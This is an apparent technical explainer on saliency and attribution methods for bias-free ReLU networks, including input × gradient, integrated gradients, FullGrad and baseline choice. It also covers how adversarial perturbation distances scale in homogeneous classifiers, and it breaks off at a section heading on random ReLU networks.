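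Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation at a reference input. In a bias-free ReLU network, every neuron is zero at the zero input. Ancona and colleagues prove that DeepLIFT with the zero input as its reference agrees with LRP. Input × gradient, integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT therefore all produce the same map in such a network.

This is true only of the simplest LRP rule. Another rule, LRP-γ, gives extra weight to positive contributions. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) describes the maps for γ = 0, which equal input × gradient, as typically noisy and those for larger γ as more robust. In a bias-free network, the LRP-γ attributions also scale with the input and add up to the logit, so we can't use these two properties to judge which rule is better.

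### Removing the biases from ImageNet classifiers

Hesse and colleagues trained three networks on ImageNet, each with and without biases, to test how much accuracy a classifier loses without them. Their ResNet-50 variant had no normalization layers, so removing the explicit biases was enough to make it homogeneous. Top-5 accuracy is the percentage of images whose true class is among the five with the highest logits. The gap is the average difference between input × gradient and integrated gradients, as a percentage of integrated gradients.

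| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without | Gap with biases | Gap without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21 | 78.54 | 79.0 | 1.2 |
| VGG16 | 90.44 | 90.25 | 97.8 | 0.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56 | 91.12 | 93.8 | 0.0 |

Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The gap nearly disappeared, as the theory predicts. Hesse and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the numerical approximation of the integral. But when the gradient is constant, even a single step gives the exact integral, so rounding seems a more likely cause.

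The large gaps for the ordinary networks may overstate how much the two heat maps differ. The measure divides the difference at each pixel by that pixel's integrated gradient, so pixels with almost no attribution can dominate the average. A gap of 98% doesn't mean that the heat maps have nothing in common.

They then checked whether the attributions identify the pixels that matter, using four masking scores. Each score replaces a growing share of the pixels with a heavily blurred version of the image:

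- **Keep positive** masks the pixels with positive attributions, starting with the smallest, and tracks the logit. A good map keeps the logit high.
- **Keep negative** does the same for negative attributions, so a good map keeps the logit low.
- **Keep absolute** keeps the pixels with the largest attributions of either sign and tracks accuracy, which should stay high.
- **Remove absolute** masks those pixels first, so accuracy should fall quickly.

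The bias-free AlexNet had these scores:

| Attribution | Gradients needed | Keep positive (higher is better) | Keep negative (lower) | Keep absolute (higher) | Remove absolute (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 3.81 | 3.81 | 13.52 | 13.50 |
| Gradient | 1 | 3.87 | 4.34 | 19.75 | 11.25 |
| Expected gradients | 1 | 5.41 | 3.19 | 19.47 | 13.19 |
| Integrated gradients | 128 | 7.38 | 2.21 | 21.79 | 11.68 |
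| Input × gradient | 1 | 7.38 | 2.21 | 21.83 | 11.68 |

Expected gradients is a variant of integrated gradients that samples its baselines from the data. The plain gradient did well on the scores that use only absolute values but no better than random on the signed scores, presumably because the sign of a derivative doesn't indicate whether a pixel's current value supports the class.

The last two rows had to agree, because the two methods are mathematically the same in this network. Both beat the other one-gradient methods on three of the four scores. The experiment doesn't show that removing biases improves input × gradient, since Hesse and colleagues didn't report its scores for the ordinary AlexNet. Integrated gradients scored better on the ordinary network than on the bias-free one, but scores are hard to compare between the networks because their accuracy and logit sizes differ.

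In a third experiment, they multiplied the ImageNet test images by a factor α below 1. As in the experiment by Geng and colleagues, only the network with biases lost accuracy. They also compared attributions for individual images at full contrast and at α = 0.3. The bias-free network produced identical normalized heat maps at both contrasts, while the heat maps from the network with biases changed with the contrast and also differed between input × gradient and integrated gradients.

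### Cheaper attributions during training

Hesse and colleagues were mainly interested in attribution priors, which are penalties added to the training loss to discourage a network from relying on the wrong features. Training with such a penalty requires new attributions at every step, so a method that needs a hundred gradients per image is impractical.

They tested this on a US health survey of 13,000 people. A small network predicted from 118 medical attributes who would still be alive ten years later. They drew 200 random subsets of 100 people each to simulate scarce data. The penalty favored networks whose attributions concentrated on a few attributes, which can reduce overfitting on such small samples.

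Training a bias-free network with a penalty on its input × gradient attributions gave better predictions than using the other attribution methods that need only one gradient. Removing the biases without adding the penalty made almost no difference, so the improvement came from penalizing the attributions. Expected gradients needed about 32 samples per input to match input × gradient, and did slightly better with more. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a training step took 0.0086 seconds with input × gradient, about 130 times faster than the 1.12 seconds with expected gradients at 32 samples.

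*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar shortcut to look for circuits in language models. A circuit is a small set of neurons that accounts for a particular behavior. The paper compares pairs of phrases such as "The parents" and "The parent," which need different verb forms, and scores each neuron by multiplying the change in its activation by a gradient.

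Arora and colleagues compute this gradient with the attention weights, normalization divisors and SiLU gates frozen. They cite Euler's theorem to halve the gradient at the gated layers, which then have degree 2. This is the factor 1/k from above, with k = 2.

In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb. The method beat integrated gradients in almost all settings and needed one backward pass instead of ten. These tests used the original model, so the result doesn't depend on the frozen copy being a good approximation. But the copy's gradient differs from the model's, so the result is evidence that the shortcut is useful, not an example of the exact equality.

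### Pixels at the baseline get no credit

Input × gradient assigns nothing to a feature whose value is zero. At (0, 1) in the running example, the gradient is (1, 1) but the attributions are (0, 1). If a classifier recognizes a black cat by its fur, and black pixels have the value zero, the fur gets no attribution. Integrated gradients likewise assign nothing to a feature at its baseline value, whatever the baseline. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) describes these attributions as an accumulated gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline, which is zero for such a feature.

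Which pixels can get credit depends on the preprocessing. If the pipeline subtracts a mean color before the first layer, pixels of that color become zero and get no credit, while black pixels can get some. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline for object recognition. After mean subtraction, the line from a black image to x generally doesn't lie on a ray from the origin, so input × gradient no longer equals integrated gradients from that baseline, and the full integral is necessary.

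The plain gradient still has an entry for each zero-valued pixel, but multiplying by the input discards it. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) studies a matrix that contains the input × gradient attributions for every class, with an extra column for biases. The gradient can be recovered from this matrix only for nonzero features. Armenta does not claim that the matrix gives good attributions.

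### An exact sum does not make a map faithful

An exact sum does not make the individual attributions accurate, since assigning the whole logit to the top-left pixel would also give an exact sum. In the running example at (3, 1), setting x₁ to zero leaves f unchanged at 1, although its attribution of −6 suggests that f would rise to 7. As x₁ falls from 3 to 2, f rises to 3, but then the second ReLU switches off and f falls back to 1 as x₁ reaches zero. The attribution of 7 for x₂ is correct, since setting x₂ to zero lowers f from 1 to −6.

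A gradient saliency map can also assign zero to a feature that affects the output. For example, a bias-free ReLU network can compute the homogeneous function min(x₁, x₂). At (1, 3), the gradient is (1, 0), so x₁ gets all the attribution, although setting either feature to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this case and note that another method, which averages over the orders in which one can introduce the features, gives each of them 1/2. They regard the choice between the two answers as somewhat subjective.

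Ancona and colleagues turn this into a general test. An attribution method satisfies "sensitivity-n" if, for every set of n features, the attributions add up to the change in output from setting those features to zero. Completeness is the case where n is the total number of features. They prove that none of the methods they study can satisfy the condition for every n unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature isn't enough to describe how features interact.

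According to *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025), for a smooth enough model, any attribution method that satisfies completeness and two other common axioms equals input × gradient plus a remainder. Such a method may therefore share known faults of input × gradient, such as a tendency to highlight edges regardless of what the network has learned.

Deletion tests can provide evidence about faithfulness, but their results may depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) ranked more than 15 attribution methods for a ResNet-50 and found that the ranking depended heavily on the choice of replacement, such as noise, a constant color or a local average. All the masking scores above used blurring, so another replacement might have changed them.

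*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) addresses part of this problem. It first fine-tunes every network on images with missing patches, so that such images are no longer unlike the network's training data. It then divides each image into 16 patches, deletes one at a time and records how far the logit falls. A method's score is the rank correlation between these drops and the total attribution it gives each patch. Different replacements for the deleted patch gave nearly the same ranking of methods, with rank correlations of 0.96 and 0.99.

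Removing batch normalization from a ResNet-50 improved the scores of all the attribution methods tested, and removing the remaining biases improved almost all of them further. This is the best available evidence that bias-free networks have more accurate attributions. The loss of accuracy was somewhat larger than in 2021. Before fine-tuning, top-1 accuracy was 75.81% without batch normalization and 73.51% without biases as well. Across all the networks tested, those with lower accuracy tended to have better attribution scores, so some of the improvement may come from the networks being simpler.

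On the ordinary ResNet-50, even the best general-purpose method scored only 0.25, where a perfect ranking scores 1. BagNet-33, a network designed to be easy to explain, scored 0.797. It classifies an image by adding up evidence from small patches, which suits this test particularly well.

### Tasks that need biases

A bias-free network always outputs zero for a zero input. In a medical model whose features measure deviations from the average patient, the prediction for the average patient would therefore have to be zero. Adding an output bias removes this constraint, and the attributions then add up to the difference between a patient's prediction and the average patient's prediction.

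But an output bias can't produce a threshold. Suppose a risk stays constant until blood pressure is 20 points above average and rises from there. A homogeneous function of one variable can bend only at zero, so a model of this risk needs a hidden bias. With several features, the same restriction applies along every ray from the average patient, so if all of a patient's deviations double, the predicted difference from the average patient must double too. Hesse and colleagues found that removing biases reduced accuracy only slightly in their experiments, but recommend checking whether a particular model can do without them before relying on the method.

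## How can a saliency map account for biases?

When a network has hidden biases, input × gradient and integrated gradients can disagree about whether a feature matters at all. In the biased running example,

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 3·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ − 2),

the output at (9, 3) is 9, and the two methods give these attributions:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | −18 | 21 | 3 |
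| Integrated gradients from zero | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Input × gradient uses only the gradient at (9, 3), which is (−2, 7). Integrated gradients average the gradient over the points (9t, 3t) for t from 0 to 1. The second preactivation at these points is 3t − 2, so the second ReLU becomes active at t = 2/3. The gradient is (1, 1) before that point and (−2, 7) after it. The average is (0, 3), and multiplying by the input gives (0, 9).

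The input × gradient attributions sum to 6 less than the output, and this gap is the bias term. Integrated gradients distribute that 6 over the features, adding 18 to x₁'s attribution and subtracting 12 from x₂'s. Deleting features gives a third answer, because f falls by 6 if x₁ is set to zero and by 21 if x₂ is. Input × gradient agrees with deletion on x₂ but is far off on x₁, while integrated gradients disagree with deletion on both.

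### Why one number per feature is not enough

Srinivas and Fleuret prove that, for piecewise linear functions in general, no saliency map can have two desirable properties at once. Suppose the input x has D features, so the map S(x) consists of D numbers, and f(x) = w·x + b on some linear region.

- Weak dependence means that S is constant on the region and depends only on w and b.
- Completeness means that a single rule φ recovers the output from the map and the input: φ(S(x), x) = f(x) for every function and every input.

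This definition of completeness is looser than the earlier one, because φ may combine the map and the input in any way instead of only summing attributions. The plain gradient has weak dependence. Integrated gradients satisfy the version of completeness that recovers f(x) − f(x′) for a baseline x′.

The proof is by parameter count. An affine function has D weights and a constant, and weak dependence requires the map to compress these D + 1 numbers into D. Two different affine functions must then share a map, so the rule φ would return the same outputs for both throughout the region, although the functions differ there. In the running example, −2x₁ + 7x₂ + 6 and −2x₁ + 7x₂ both have the gradient (−2, 7), so no rule can determine from the gradient whether the output at (9, 3) is 9 or 3.

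The proof also requires the map to vary continuously with w and b, because otherwise one could encode D + 1 real numbers as D real numbers by interleaving their digits.

The result does not apply to bias-free networks, because b is zero on every region. The D weights are then enough, and the gradient has both properties, with φ(S, x) = S·x. Srinivas and Fleuret mention this exception in their proof but treat it as a corner case.

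### Integrated gradients within one region

Srinivas and Fleuret argue that integrated gradients are counterintuitive because they lack weak dependence. Their example is a function equal to x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, to 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1, and to 0 otherwise. With a baseline of zero, the attributions are:

| Input | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) |
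| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | (10, 6) |

The function is more sensitive to x₁ at all three points, but x₁ ranks second at the first point, ties at the second, and ranks first only at the third.

No ReLU network computes this function, because it is discontinuous. At (0.5, 1) it equals 3.5, and it drops to 0 as soon as x₂ rises above 1. But a ReLU network can compute

h(x) = x₁ + 2·ReLU(x₁ − 1) + 3x₂ − 2·ReLU(x₂ − 1),

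which agrees with the original function wherever both inputs are at most 1 or both are above 1. It therefore has the same gradients and attributions at the three points.

The continuous version makes the attributions look much more reasonable. It is the sum of a function of x₁ and a function of x₂, so each feature's contribution is unambiguous. At (4, 4), the x₁ term is 10 and the x₂ term is 6. Kavak and Wachinger (2026) point out in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* that every path from the baseline to the input gives the same attributions for such additive models. The example shows that sensitivity and contribution can rank features differently, which is a reason to say which of the two a map displays. I don't think it shows a fault in integrated gradients.

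The biased running example is harder to interpret because its features interact. The gradient is (−2, 7) at (7.5, 2.5), (9, 3) and (18, 6), but integrated gradients give x₁ attributions of 3, 0 and −18, respectively.

### Full-gradients

If D numbers are too few, a saliency map can use more. Srinivas and Fleuret keep the input gradient and add a number b_j ∂f/∂b_j for each bias b_j, which they call a bias-gradient. The input gradient and the bias-gradients together are the full-gradients. At (9, 3) in the running example, the input gradient is (−2, 7) and the bias-gradient for the bias of −2 is 6, so the output is (−2)(9) + (7)(3) + 6 = 9. All three numbers are constant throughout the region, so full-gradients are complete and weakly dependent.

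The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is flat at x = 2, where its output is 1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero attribute all of this output to x, while full-gradients attribute all of it to the output bias. Srinivas and Fleuret prefer full-gradients because they require no baseline. However, part of the explanation then refers to parameters inside the network, which doesn't help someone who wants to know about pixels.

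Completeness alone requires only one extra number, the total effect of the biases, which is the extra column in Armenta's matrix. Away from kinks, this total depends only on the function, but the individual bias-gradients also depend on how the network computes it. For example, ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) − 1 equals x, and at x = 2 its three bias-gradients are 1, 0 and −1. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes the same function but has no biases, so it has no bias-gradients.

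Full-gradients therefore violate implementation invariance, Sundararajan and colleagues' requirement that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs get the same attributions.

### From an exact decomposition to a picture

A convolutional layer adds the same bias at every position of a channel, but the gradient differs from position to position. The bias-gradients of each channel therefore form a small image. Srinivas and Fleuret combine these images into a saliency map called FullGrad:

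- Take the input × gradient map and the bias-gradient image of every channel in every convolutional layer.
- Replace each entry by its absolute value.
- Rescale each image so that its smallest entry is 0 and its largest is 1.
- Enlarge the images to the size of the input and add them up.

Because FullGrad takes absolute values of the bias-gradients and rescales them, its saliency map no longer decomposes the output. Suppose two channels have bias-gradients (6, 0) and (−0.006, 0). Both become (1, 0), so a channel that lowers the score by 0.006 counts as much as one that raises it by 6. The map also leaves out the biases of fully connected layers. Srinivas and Fleuret say that the map is approximate and that their impossibility result applies to it. They chose this processing because it gave the sharpest maps.

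They tested FullGrad against the gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages maps over noisy copies of the input) and Grad-CAM (which weights the channels of a late convolutional layer by their gradients). On ImageNet, with a VGG-16 network, they blackened the least salient pixels and measured how much the top score changed. The score changed least with FullGrad. They chose the least salient pixels because, for several methods, blackening the most salient ones had about the same effect as blackening random pixels, which creates enough sharp edges to disrupt the network's predictions.

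The other main test was remove-and-retrain, on CIFAR-100, which deletes the most salient pixels from every image and trains a new network on what is left. If the map is good, the deletion should remove useful information and so reduce the new network's accuracy. FullGrad reduced accuracy the most. Retraining deals with the artifacts, but the new network may rely on cues that the original did not use, including the positions of the missing pixels.

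FullGrad did less well on MNIST, where it was tested on two tasks. The first was to turn an 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels that are evidence for 8 and against 3, with success measured by the change in log-odds. The second was to delete the least salient 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels and measure the relative change in the output. The MNIST experiments omitted the rescaling step.

| Method | 8 to 3 (higher is better) | 50% deleted (lower is better) | 70% | 90% |
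|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.41 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.12 |
| Gradient | 11.92 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 10.81 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.44 |
| FullGrad | 8.26 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| FullGrad without absolute values | 12.93 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.63 |

Taking absolute values worsened the results in the first task, where signs matter, and improved them in the second. The differences in the first task were small compared with the standard deviations, which were about 18 to 21 for every method except random deletion.

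Integrated gradients' perfect score at 50% is nearly automatic. Most of an MNIST image is black. If the baseline is also black, black pixels get no attribution, so the test deletes them first by making them black, which leaves the image unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret likewise suspect that the black-and-white images favor integrated gradients.

### Do the biases improve the picture?

Unlike input × gradient, FullGrad includes the biases and combines information from many layers. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020) argues that combining information from many layers explains FullGrad's success.

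The argument starts from the fact that, at any layer, the output equals the sum of the activations multiplied by their gradients, plus a contribution from the biases of later layers. At (9, 3) in the running example, the hidden activations are 12 and 1, and their gradients are 1 and −3. The products, 12 and −3, sum to 9 without any bias term.

Grabska-Barwińska made saliency maps from these products and compared them with maps made from the biases. Each map was tested by deleting pixels, starting with the least important, until the predicted class changed, and measuring how much of the image had been deleted. To control for artifacts, Grabska-Barwińska subtracted the result obtained with a map made for a different image. In VGG-16, the activation maps did better than the bias maps at every layer. Combining the activation maps of only the top three layers also did better than a variant of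 FullGrad that combined the biases layer by layer instead of channel by channel. Adding the input × gradient map made the result worse.

Grabska-Barwińska also removed the biases from two networks by shrinking them gradually during further training. VGG-16 recovered its full performance and ResNet-50 more than 99%. In the bias-free ResNet-50, the activation products of every layer summed to the same class score, as they should, and the signed maps became more accurate. But the best saliency maps didn't improve, so Grabska-Barwińska concluded that "completeness is not essential for interpretability."

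That conclusion seems right for choosing a heat map, though Hesse and colleagues later found that removing biases improved nearly every method they tested, which is evidence against it. The two tests differ, and the best maps for the ResNet-50 came from its top two layers, where the missing biases matter less.

An ablation by Mehri and colleagues supports Grabska-Barwińska. They took a version of FullGrad that also adds the activation products of every layer, and corrected its gradients for use in transformers. Dropping the bias terms reduced its scores by only 0.2–0.4%, whereas dropping the gradient corrections reduced them by 31–44%. Biases can still influence the map without these terms, because each layer's activations already reflect the biases of earlier layers.

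FullGrad can also fail to distinguish classes. *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?* (2026) studies a network for industrial inspection that classifies photographs of surfaces as defective or not. It reports nearly identical FullGrad maps for the two classes, while the Grad-CAM maps were complementary. It attributes the similarity to early layers, whose features do not yet separate the classes. The absolute values in FullGrad may also contribute, since they give f and −f the same map, and the two logits of a binary classifier often move in opposite directions.

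### Where is zero?

Bias terms and zero baselines both depend on which input is encoded as zero, and that choice is often arbitrary. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* tests the consequences with two networks. The first takes MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. The second takes the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, and its first-layer biases cancel the shift.

The two networks had identical gradient maps, but their input × gradient maps differed, as did their integrated gradients from a zero baseline. With a black image as the baseline, integrated gradients gave the same map for both networks, because shifting the data also moves black from 0 to −1.

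The same thing happens in the running example if we subtract 18 from x₁. The input (9, 3) becomes (−9, 3), and the biases have to change from 0 and −2 to 18 and 16.

| | Original encoding | Shifted encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 9 | 9 |
| Gradient | (−2, 7) | (−2, 7) |
| Input × gradient | (−18, 21) | (18, 21) |
| Total of the bias-gradients | 6 | −30 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | (0, 9) | (18, 21) |
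| Hidden activations × gradient | (12, −3) | (12, −3) |

The shift reverses the sign of x₁'s input × gradient attribution without changing what the network does. Full-gradients don't solve this problem. They still add up to 9, but the bias term is the value the local affine function would have at zero, so moving zero moves credit between the inputs and the biases. Zero is therefore an implicit baseline for full-gradients. The activation products in the last row don't change, which is another argument for Grabska-Barwińska's maps.

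With a black baseline, the maps stay the same only if the shift is uniform. A checkerboard shift appeared in these maps too. For its last experiment, *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* chose the shift to produce a particular picture. Shifting feature i by s_i/(∂f/∂x_i) − x_i gives it the attribution s_i. With a drawing of a cat as the target, and the shift limited to 0.3 per pixel to keep the digit visible, a cat appeared in the explanation of a digit. Of the attribution methods tested, only PatternAttribution was unaffected, because it estimates the relevant directions from the covariance of the data, which a constant shift doesn't change.

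Homogeneity also determines which point counts as zero. If a bias-free network first subtracts m from its input, it is homogeneous around m, and integrated gradients from the baseline m equal (x_i − m_i) ∂f/∂x_i. Shifting the data by any constant moves this baseline by the same amount, so even the cat would not appear in the saliency map.

The center of homogeneity is therefore a convenient baseline, but not necessarily a meaningful one. The biased running example is homogeneous around (2/3, −2/3). With that point as the baseline, the attributions at (9, 3) are about −16.7 and 25.7, compared with 0 and 9 from the origin. Both sets sum to 9, and f is zero at both baselines, so both meet Sundararajan and colleagues' recommendation that the baseline score be near zero. The function doesn't determine which baseline represents the absence of x₁ and x₂, so someone who knows what the features measure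 has to choose.

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, take the opposite view, that zero is the natural reference for an image because people and models both read images through pixel values, for which the implicit baseline is 0. But they equate zero with black, which is true only in some encodings. They also propose judging attributions by their error, meaning the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in output being explained. In the running example this error is zero for both baselines, so it can't help us choose between them.

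### Comparing baselines in practice

Kavak and Wachinger tested how much the baseline matters compared with the path. Several recent methods replace the straight line of integrated gradients with a curved path from a generative model, which also changes the baseline from a black image to noise. To separate the two effects, they straightened the curved paths but kept the endpoints, and the attributions were as good or better. When they then swapped the noise baselines between images, scores on a deletion test improved.

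The benefit came from the noise itself. Pixels are encoded from −1 (black) to 1, and each baseline pixel comes from a normal distribution around 0, clipped to that range. Straight-line integrated gradients from one such baseline matched or beat the generative methods with both classifiers on all three datasets. Averaging over several noise baselines ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures and second on the other two. This is probably because a black pixel matches its random baseline only about one time in six, so dark pixels can usually receive attribution.

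For a bias-free network this result is a little inconvenient, because only the zero baseline needs just one gradient, and noise baselines scored best.

Integrated gradients and input × gradient would have to score the same in a bias-free ReLU network, but the evidence is mixed on whether integrated gradients score better on ordinary networks. In *DeepFaith* (2025), which ranks attribution methods by ten measures of faithfulness, integrated gradients had average ranks between 5.4 and 7.6 on three ImageNet classifiers, and input × gradient between 10.7 and 12.9 (lower is better). Mehri and colleagues found much smaller differences on seven image transformers, with average deletion scores of 32.1 and 30.7, compared with 25.4 for random rankings.

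*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for moderately rich classes of models, complete and linear methods such as integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. A method is linear if its attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their attributions. The result is a reason not to expect too much of any baseline. The biased running example shows how such a method can fail, since integrated gradients from zero give x₁ no credit at (9, 3), although a small increase in x₁ lowers the output.

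This can't happen in a bias-free ReLU network. Dividing a feature's integrated gradient from a zero baseline by the feature's value, if that value isn't zero, gives the output's exact derivative with respect to that feature. The attributions therefore show how the output responds to small changes. They can still mislead about larger changes, such as deleting a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what you want to know about the model and then testing it directly on inputs chosen to answer that question.

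## How far away are adversarial perturbations in a homogeneous network?

In a homogeneous classifier, doubling an input also doubles its distance to the nearest input of another class, so the useful measure of an adversarial perturbation is its norm relative to the input's. For ReLU networks with random weights, the smallest successful perturbation provably has a relative norm of about 1/√d, where d is the number of input features. For a 28 × 28 image of a digit, d is 784, so this relative norm is about 1/28.

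### Class regions are cones

Scaling the input of a bias-free network by α > 0 doesn't change the predicted class, so a class that contains x contains the whole ray through x. Such a set is a cone, although it need not be round or even connected.

In the running example, the positive class is the 119° wedge counterclockwise from the direction (7, 2) to the direction (−1, 1). The negative class is a 169° wedge. In the remaining 72°, both ReLUs are off and f is zero.

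Suppose that adding δ changes the class at x. The point α(x + δ) has the same class as x + δ, so adding αδ changes the class at αx. The argument also works in reverse, so the successful perturbations at αx are exactly α times those at x. This gives

ρ(αx) = αρ(x) for every α > 0.

The proof uses only the fact that αδ is α times as long as δ, which is true in every norm. In the running example, the distances are:

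| Length of a perturbation | Smallest one at (3, 1) | ρ(3, 1) | ρ(6, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | (0.038, −0.132) | 0.137 | 0.275 |
| Largest change to any feature | (0.111, −0.111) | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| Sum of the absolute changes | (0, −0.143) | 0.143 | 0.286 |

In the Euclidean norm, the distance has a simple geometric form. If a ray makes an angle of less than 90° with x, its nearest point to x is the foot of the perpendicular. Let θ be the smallest angle between x and any direction that belongs to another class. Then

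ρ(x) = ‖x‖ sin θ for θ up to 90°.

At (3, 1), the nearest such direction is (7, 2), where −2x₁ + 7x₂ = 0. The distance to that line is 1/√53 ≈ 0.137 and the input has length √10, so the angle θ between the input and the line is about 2.5° (sin θ ≈ 0.043). At (6, 2), the angle is the same and the distance is twice as large.

If θ is more than 90°, the shortest way into another class is to shrink the input almost to zero and then step across. For example, the input (−1, −2) has a score of −9 and is 108° from the nearest positive direction, so its distance to the positive class is its own length, √5. In a bias-free network that predicts at least two classes, ρ(x) can therefore never exceed ‖x‖. With biases, it can. The classifier x₁ + 10 is positive at x₁ = 1, and x₁ must move by 11, eleven times the input's length, before the class changes.

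Fixed hidden biases also break the proportionality. With the bias of −2 inside the second ReLU, the distance is 0.96 at (3, 1) and 1.24 at (9, 3), so tripling the input makes the distance only 1.3 times as large. By the joint scaling rule, tripling the bias too, to −6, makes the distance at (9, 3) three times 0.96.

The cones arise whenever all logits are homogeneous of the same degree k, not just degree 1, because scaling the input by α multiplies each logit by α^k, which preserves their order. The formulas for ρ therefore hold for every degree, including 0.

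### Perturbation budgets and dim images

Robustness tests usually fix a budget ε and check whether any perturbation of length at most ε changes the class. With ε = 0.2, the running example fails the test at (3, 1) and passes it at (6, 2), although the two inputs differ only in scale. For a bias-free classifier without limits on the pixel values, halving the brightness of every test image changes the result exactly as doubling ε would. If a dark dataset and a bright one are compared at the same ε, the result may therefore mostly reflect the difference in brightness.

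Measuring the budget relative to the norm of the input avoids this problem. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, divide each distance by the norm of the input. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, rescale all their test images to the same norm. An absolute budget still makes sense if the perturbation has a natural size, as sensor noise does.

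The scaling rule is inexact for real images because their pixel values are limited to a fixed range, say 0 to 1. If x + δ is a valid image, so is every dimmed copy α(x + δ) with 0 < α < 1. The smallest valid adversarial perturbation of αx is therefore at most α times that of x, but it can be smaller because dimming leaves room to brighten pixels that were at or near 1.

The running example shows the effect at (1, 1/3), which has the same direction as (3, 1). The shortest unrestricted perturbation would raise x₁ above 1, so the shortest valid one lowers x₂ to 2/7 instead and has length 0.0476. At half the brightness, x₁ can rise without exceeding 1, and the distance is 0.0229, slightly less than half of 0.0476.

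The pixel range matters even more for attacks that change only a few pixels. In a bias-free network, the number of pixels an attack must change does not depend on the input's scale, but the change to each pixel may be too large to be valid. Daniely and Schacham illustrate this with a linear classifier that has d inputs between −1 and 1, weights of at most 1/√d in absolute value, and a score of at least 1. Changing one pixel by t changes the score by at most t/√d, so t must be at least √d to flip the sign. For d = 784, the pixel must change by at least 28, but the allowed range is only 2 wide.

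If the pipeline subtracts a mean m from the input of a bias-free network, the cones meet at m, and the scaling rule becomes

ρ(m + α(x − m)) = αρ(x).

The budget should then be compared with ‖x − m‖, which measures contrast. In the earlier example with m = (1, 2) and x = (4, 3), the network receives (3, 1), so the distance is 0.137. Tripling the contrast triples the distance to 0.412, while tripling the brightness raises it to 3.71, which is 27 times the original distance.

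### Why the size of the Jacobian does not measure robustness

A small gradient means that small changes to the input have little effect on the score, but it does not guarantee that the classifier is robust. Dividing the running example's output weights by 100 reduces the norm of its gradient from 7.28 to 0.073 everywhere on its region without moving any class boundary, so every adversarial distance stays the same.

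The gradient norm is no better for comparing inputs to one network. In the running example, three inputs in the same linear region have these distances:

| Input | f | Gradient norm | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 2.01) | 0.07 | 7.28 | 0.0096 |
| (3, 1) | 1 | 7.28 | 0.137 |
| (30, 10) | 10 | 7.28 | 1.37 |

The linearized distance, which is the margin divided by the norm of its gradient, solves both problems. Scaling the output weights multiplies the margin and its gradient by the same factor, so the ratio does not change. Scaling the input of a bias-free network multiplies the margin but not its gradient, so the ratio grows with the input, as ρ does. With more than two classes, the linearized distance is the smallest such ratio over all rival classes. Etmann and colleagues prove that it equals ρ(x) if the scores are affine in a ball around x that reaches the nearest boundary.

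Without that condition, the linearized distance can overestimate or underestimate the true distance. At (1, 2) in the running example, f is 3 and the gradient is (1, 1), so the linearized distance is 3/√2 ≈ 2.12. The true distance to the negative class is only 1.65, because the gradient changes on the way to the boundary. Moving from (1, 2) directly against this gradient never reaches the negative class, because beyond (−0.5, 0.5) both ReLUs are off and f stays at zero.

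### From distance to angle

Euler's identity turns the linearized distance into an angle. Since f(x) = ⟨∇f(x), x⟩ in a bias-free network,

|f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos φ|,

where φ is the angle between the input and the gradient. At (3, 1), φ is 87.5°, which is 90° minus the 2.5° to the class boundary. The two angles add up to 90° because the boundary is perpendicular to the gradient. Etmann and colleagues prove the corresponding result for several classes, with the margin in place of f. The right-hand side is the alignment of the input with the gradient.

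To the extent that the linear estimate is good, adversarial perturbations are therefore small when the gradient is almost perpendicular to the input, but homogeneity does not guarantee that it is. For example, the bias-free network ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) computes x₁, and its gradient at (1, 0) points in the same direction as the input, so the distance to the decision boundary equals the length of the input.

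In high dimensions, however, two unrelated directions are usually almost perpendicular. The squares of a unit vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so if its direction is random, each square averages 1/d by symmetry. The cosine between a random direction and a fixed one is therefore typically about 1/√d in magnitude. For d = 784, the angle is typically about 2° from perpendicular. For a color image of 224 × 224 pixels, d is 150,528 and the difference shrinks to about 0.15°.

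### Random ReLU networks

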